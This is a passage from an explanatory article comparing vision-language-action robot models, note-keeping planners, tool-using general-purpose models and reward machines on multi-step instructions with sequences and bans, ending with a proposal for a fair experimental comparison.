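$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) \propto \pi^p(a \mid v) \cdot \mathcal{L}(\ell \mid v, a)$$

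In the first stage, the action expert receives images but no instruction, and learns which movements are plausible in a scene. In the second stage, it also receives the instruction and learns which of those movements match it. The robot trained this way handled the two-task prompt well. Its remaining failures included moving on too early and confusing the target with similar objects.

APT also did better on LIBERO-PRO, which swaps the positions of objects or names a different object in the instruction. Its best version averaged a 27% success rate, compared with 11% for π0.5 and 0% for OpenVLA and π0. But in a comparison by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, APT succeeded on 24.4% of the changed tasks, below π0.5's 39.0%, mainly because it almost always failed when the surrounding scene changed. APT also has no long-term memory, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues list as a limitation for tasks with many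 steps.

### A written memory

In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026), a vision-language model keeps notes for the robot. At each decision it reads the instruction $\ell$, the current observation $o_t$ and its previous note $m_{t-1}$. It then writes a new note and a short command $c_t$ for the VLA:

$$(m_t, c_t) \sim \pi_{high}(\,\cdot \mid o_t, m_{t-1}, \ell), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_{low}(\,\cdot \mid o_t, c_t)$$

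One task was to pick up a radio, press its button and put it back on the table. Without notes, π0.5 skipped the button and went straight to putting the radio down. The notes recorded that the robot had picked up the radio and that pressing the button came next.

The table gives the average share of stages completed, which is more generous than the share of tasks completed.

| Task | π0.5 | π0.5 with notes |
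|---|---|---|
| Turn on a radio (simulated) | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Scan and sort one package (simulated) | 41.7% | 63.9% |
| Scan four packages (simulated) | 31.3% | 46.9% |
| Put a block on a plate (real robot) | 62.5% | 66.3% |

Memory is probably not the only reason for these gains. In the single-package task, the largest improvements came at the beginning. The share of runs that completed the first stage, in which the robot follows the package, rose from 50% to 100%, although the robot had nothing to remember yet. The share that put the package in the final bin stayed at 25%. The separately trained vision-language model may have helped by giving the VLA clearer commands. Xu, Li and Ye give no confidence intervals for the simulated tasks.

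Notes can't correct poor movements either. With notes, the robot pressed the radio's button in only 10% of all runs, and Xu, Li and Ye report that repeated attempts could fail even when the notes correctly listed pressing the button as the next step.

### A language model that gives the orders

π0.7 can also take its commands from another model. In one example, a person talked the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not trained on. Ai and colleagues then used recordings of such coaching to train a second network that issues the steps itself. Unlike the VLA with notes, π0.7 receives both the current step and the overall task in its prompt.

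A more radical version removes the VLA and lets a general-purpose model move the robot. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (Pikus, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), the model names the objects it needs, and software finds them in the camera images and reports their positions. The model then chooses where to move the grippers and keeps a to-do list. With these tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts across ten real-world tasks.

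MolmoAct2, a VLA, succeeded in a third of its attempts at the same tasks. It put a Rubik's cube in a bowl in all three attempts, but failed all three times when asked to put the cube behind the bowl, often dropping it into the bowl instead. When asked to put exactly three bananas in a bin, it kept adding more.

Astra took nearly seven minutes and cost $4.87 per task, so Pikus and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, to do the same job. Before training, its plans had the right objects, destination and order in 95% of simulated scenes, but it completed only 8.3% of the tasks because most of its movement commands were wrong. After training on 40 simple simulated tasks, it completed 74.0% of the test tasks, compared with 72.2% for Astra. It also matched Astra's score of 29 out of 30 on the real robot, at about a seventeenth of the cost.

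That practice was reinforcement learning, for which Pikus and colleagues wrote rewards by hand for each type of task. They gave partial credit for approaching, gripping, lifting and carrying an object, and a much larger reward for success. A formal language could replace some of this manual work, because it provides a systematic way to build such rewards from simpler tests.

General-purpose models do worse than specialised policies on some kinds of task. On RoboDojo in September, Astra succeeded on 22.5% of tasks overall, slightly more than the best specialised policy, but on only 8.3% of the long tasks, compared with 19.5% for that policy. Astra also did worse on tasks that require precision.

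### Where "then" and "never" get their meaning

The written note plays the same role as a reward machine's state. A reward machine updates its state by a fixed rule, but the next note comes from a trained network, which can interpret the instruction differently each time.

| System | What stores progress | What fixes "then" and "never" | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | Recent images and the state of the scene | Patterns in the training data | The prompt and the robot's behaviour |
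| VLA with notes | A written note | The note-writing model's reading of the instruction | Notes and commands, as the robot works |
| General-purpose model with tools | The conversation and a to-do list | The model's reading of the instruction | The plan, the list and each command |
| Reward machine | The machine state | The edges of the machine | Every edge, before training starts |

A ban ("never") is harder for a system with notes to follow than a sequence ("then"). In Xu, Li and Ye's design, the VLA receives only the current command. Suppose the instruction is to put a cup on a shelf and never pass it over the laptop. If the command is "move the cup to the shelf", the VLA chooses the route without receiving the ban. The note-writing model would have to repeat the ban in every command. None of their tasks contains such a ban, so the experiments don't show whether the model would do this.

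In a reward machine, every state can have an edge to failure, so the ban applies until the task ends. The agent still has to learn to obey it.

Notes can record events nobody planned for, which gives them one practical advantage over a machine state. When the real robot failed to grip the block, the note could include the failure, and the next command was to open the gripper and try again. A reward machine records a failed grip only if someone has included a proposition for it.

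Both kinds of record depend on perception, so a note that the robot has pressed the button can be wrong, just as a label can. But Xu, Li and Ye can at least use the notes and commands to tell whether a robot planned the wrong step or planned the right step and missed the button.

### Tasks that are hard to put into symbols

π0.7's tests include instructions to pick up "an object I would use to eat soup" and to pick up the fruit on the largest plate. A VLA can attempt either instruction immediately, whereas a reward machine would need a new proposition for each, which the agent would have to learn to recognise.

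Some goals are hard to describe even in ordinary language. Ai and colleagues give the example of how a neatly folded T-shirt should look. They use an image-generating model that takes the current view and the next step and gives the robot a picture of what the scene should look like shortly afterwards. To train an agent on the same task with a reward machine, someone would need a proposition such as "the shirt is folded" and a classifier that judges whether it is true, including how many creases are acceptable.

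VLAs also have much more evidence from real robots. Li and colleagues ran their experiments entirely in simulation, as did Parac and Ardon. By October 2026, Physical Intelligence was offering its latest models to outside developers, who could upload recordings from their own robots and fine-tune a model on them (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies of large robot models includes an agent trained with a reward machine, and neither Li and colleagues nor Parac and Ardon tested a VLA. The closest comparison is in APT, which was compared with CaP-X, a system in which a language model writes a program that calls ready-made robot skills. On the six LIBERO-PRO tests with results for both, CaP-X averaged 18% and the best version of APT averaged 33%. However, the CaP-X program only chose actions and did not compute a reward, and the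 robot did not practise.

The results on each side come from such different conditions that comparing the percentages would be misleading. A fair test would have to match at least five things:

- **Tasks:** Both agents should face the same new combinations, including lasting bans and goals that are hard to formalise. A person or an independent program should judge success, since the reward machine's own labels may be wrong.
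- **Perception:** Li and colleagues' robot agent received the exact positions of objects, while VLAs work from images. This can matter more than the choice of method. Astra's success on the real tasks fell from 96.7% to 36.7% when it used a different set of tools.
- **Data:** The count should include labels as well as recordings. Li and colleagues' recordings came with labels for every step, while a VLA needs only one instruction per recording.
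- **Pretraining:** Both agents should start from the same pretrained model. Otherwise the test mostly compares a small new network with one that has already learned from years of robot data.
- **Practice:** Li and colleagues' robot agents practised each test task for millions of steps. The VLAs in the tests above only copied recordings of the training tasks and never practised the new combinations.

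A first experiment could use the two-task prompt from APT. One copy of π0.5 could receive the whole prompt, a second could receive commands from a model that keeps notes, and a third could receive commands from a reward machine that gets its labels from the same cameras. Testing all three without practice would show which kind of memory works best. Copies in each setup could then practise for the same number of steps, with the reward machine scoring one group of copies and a vision-language model that judges the whole task scoring another. If the machine's rewards led to better results in all three setups, the benefit would come from the reward itself and not just from reminding the robot what to do next.
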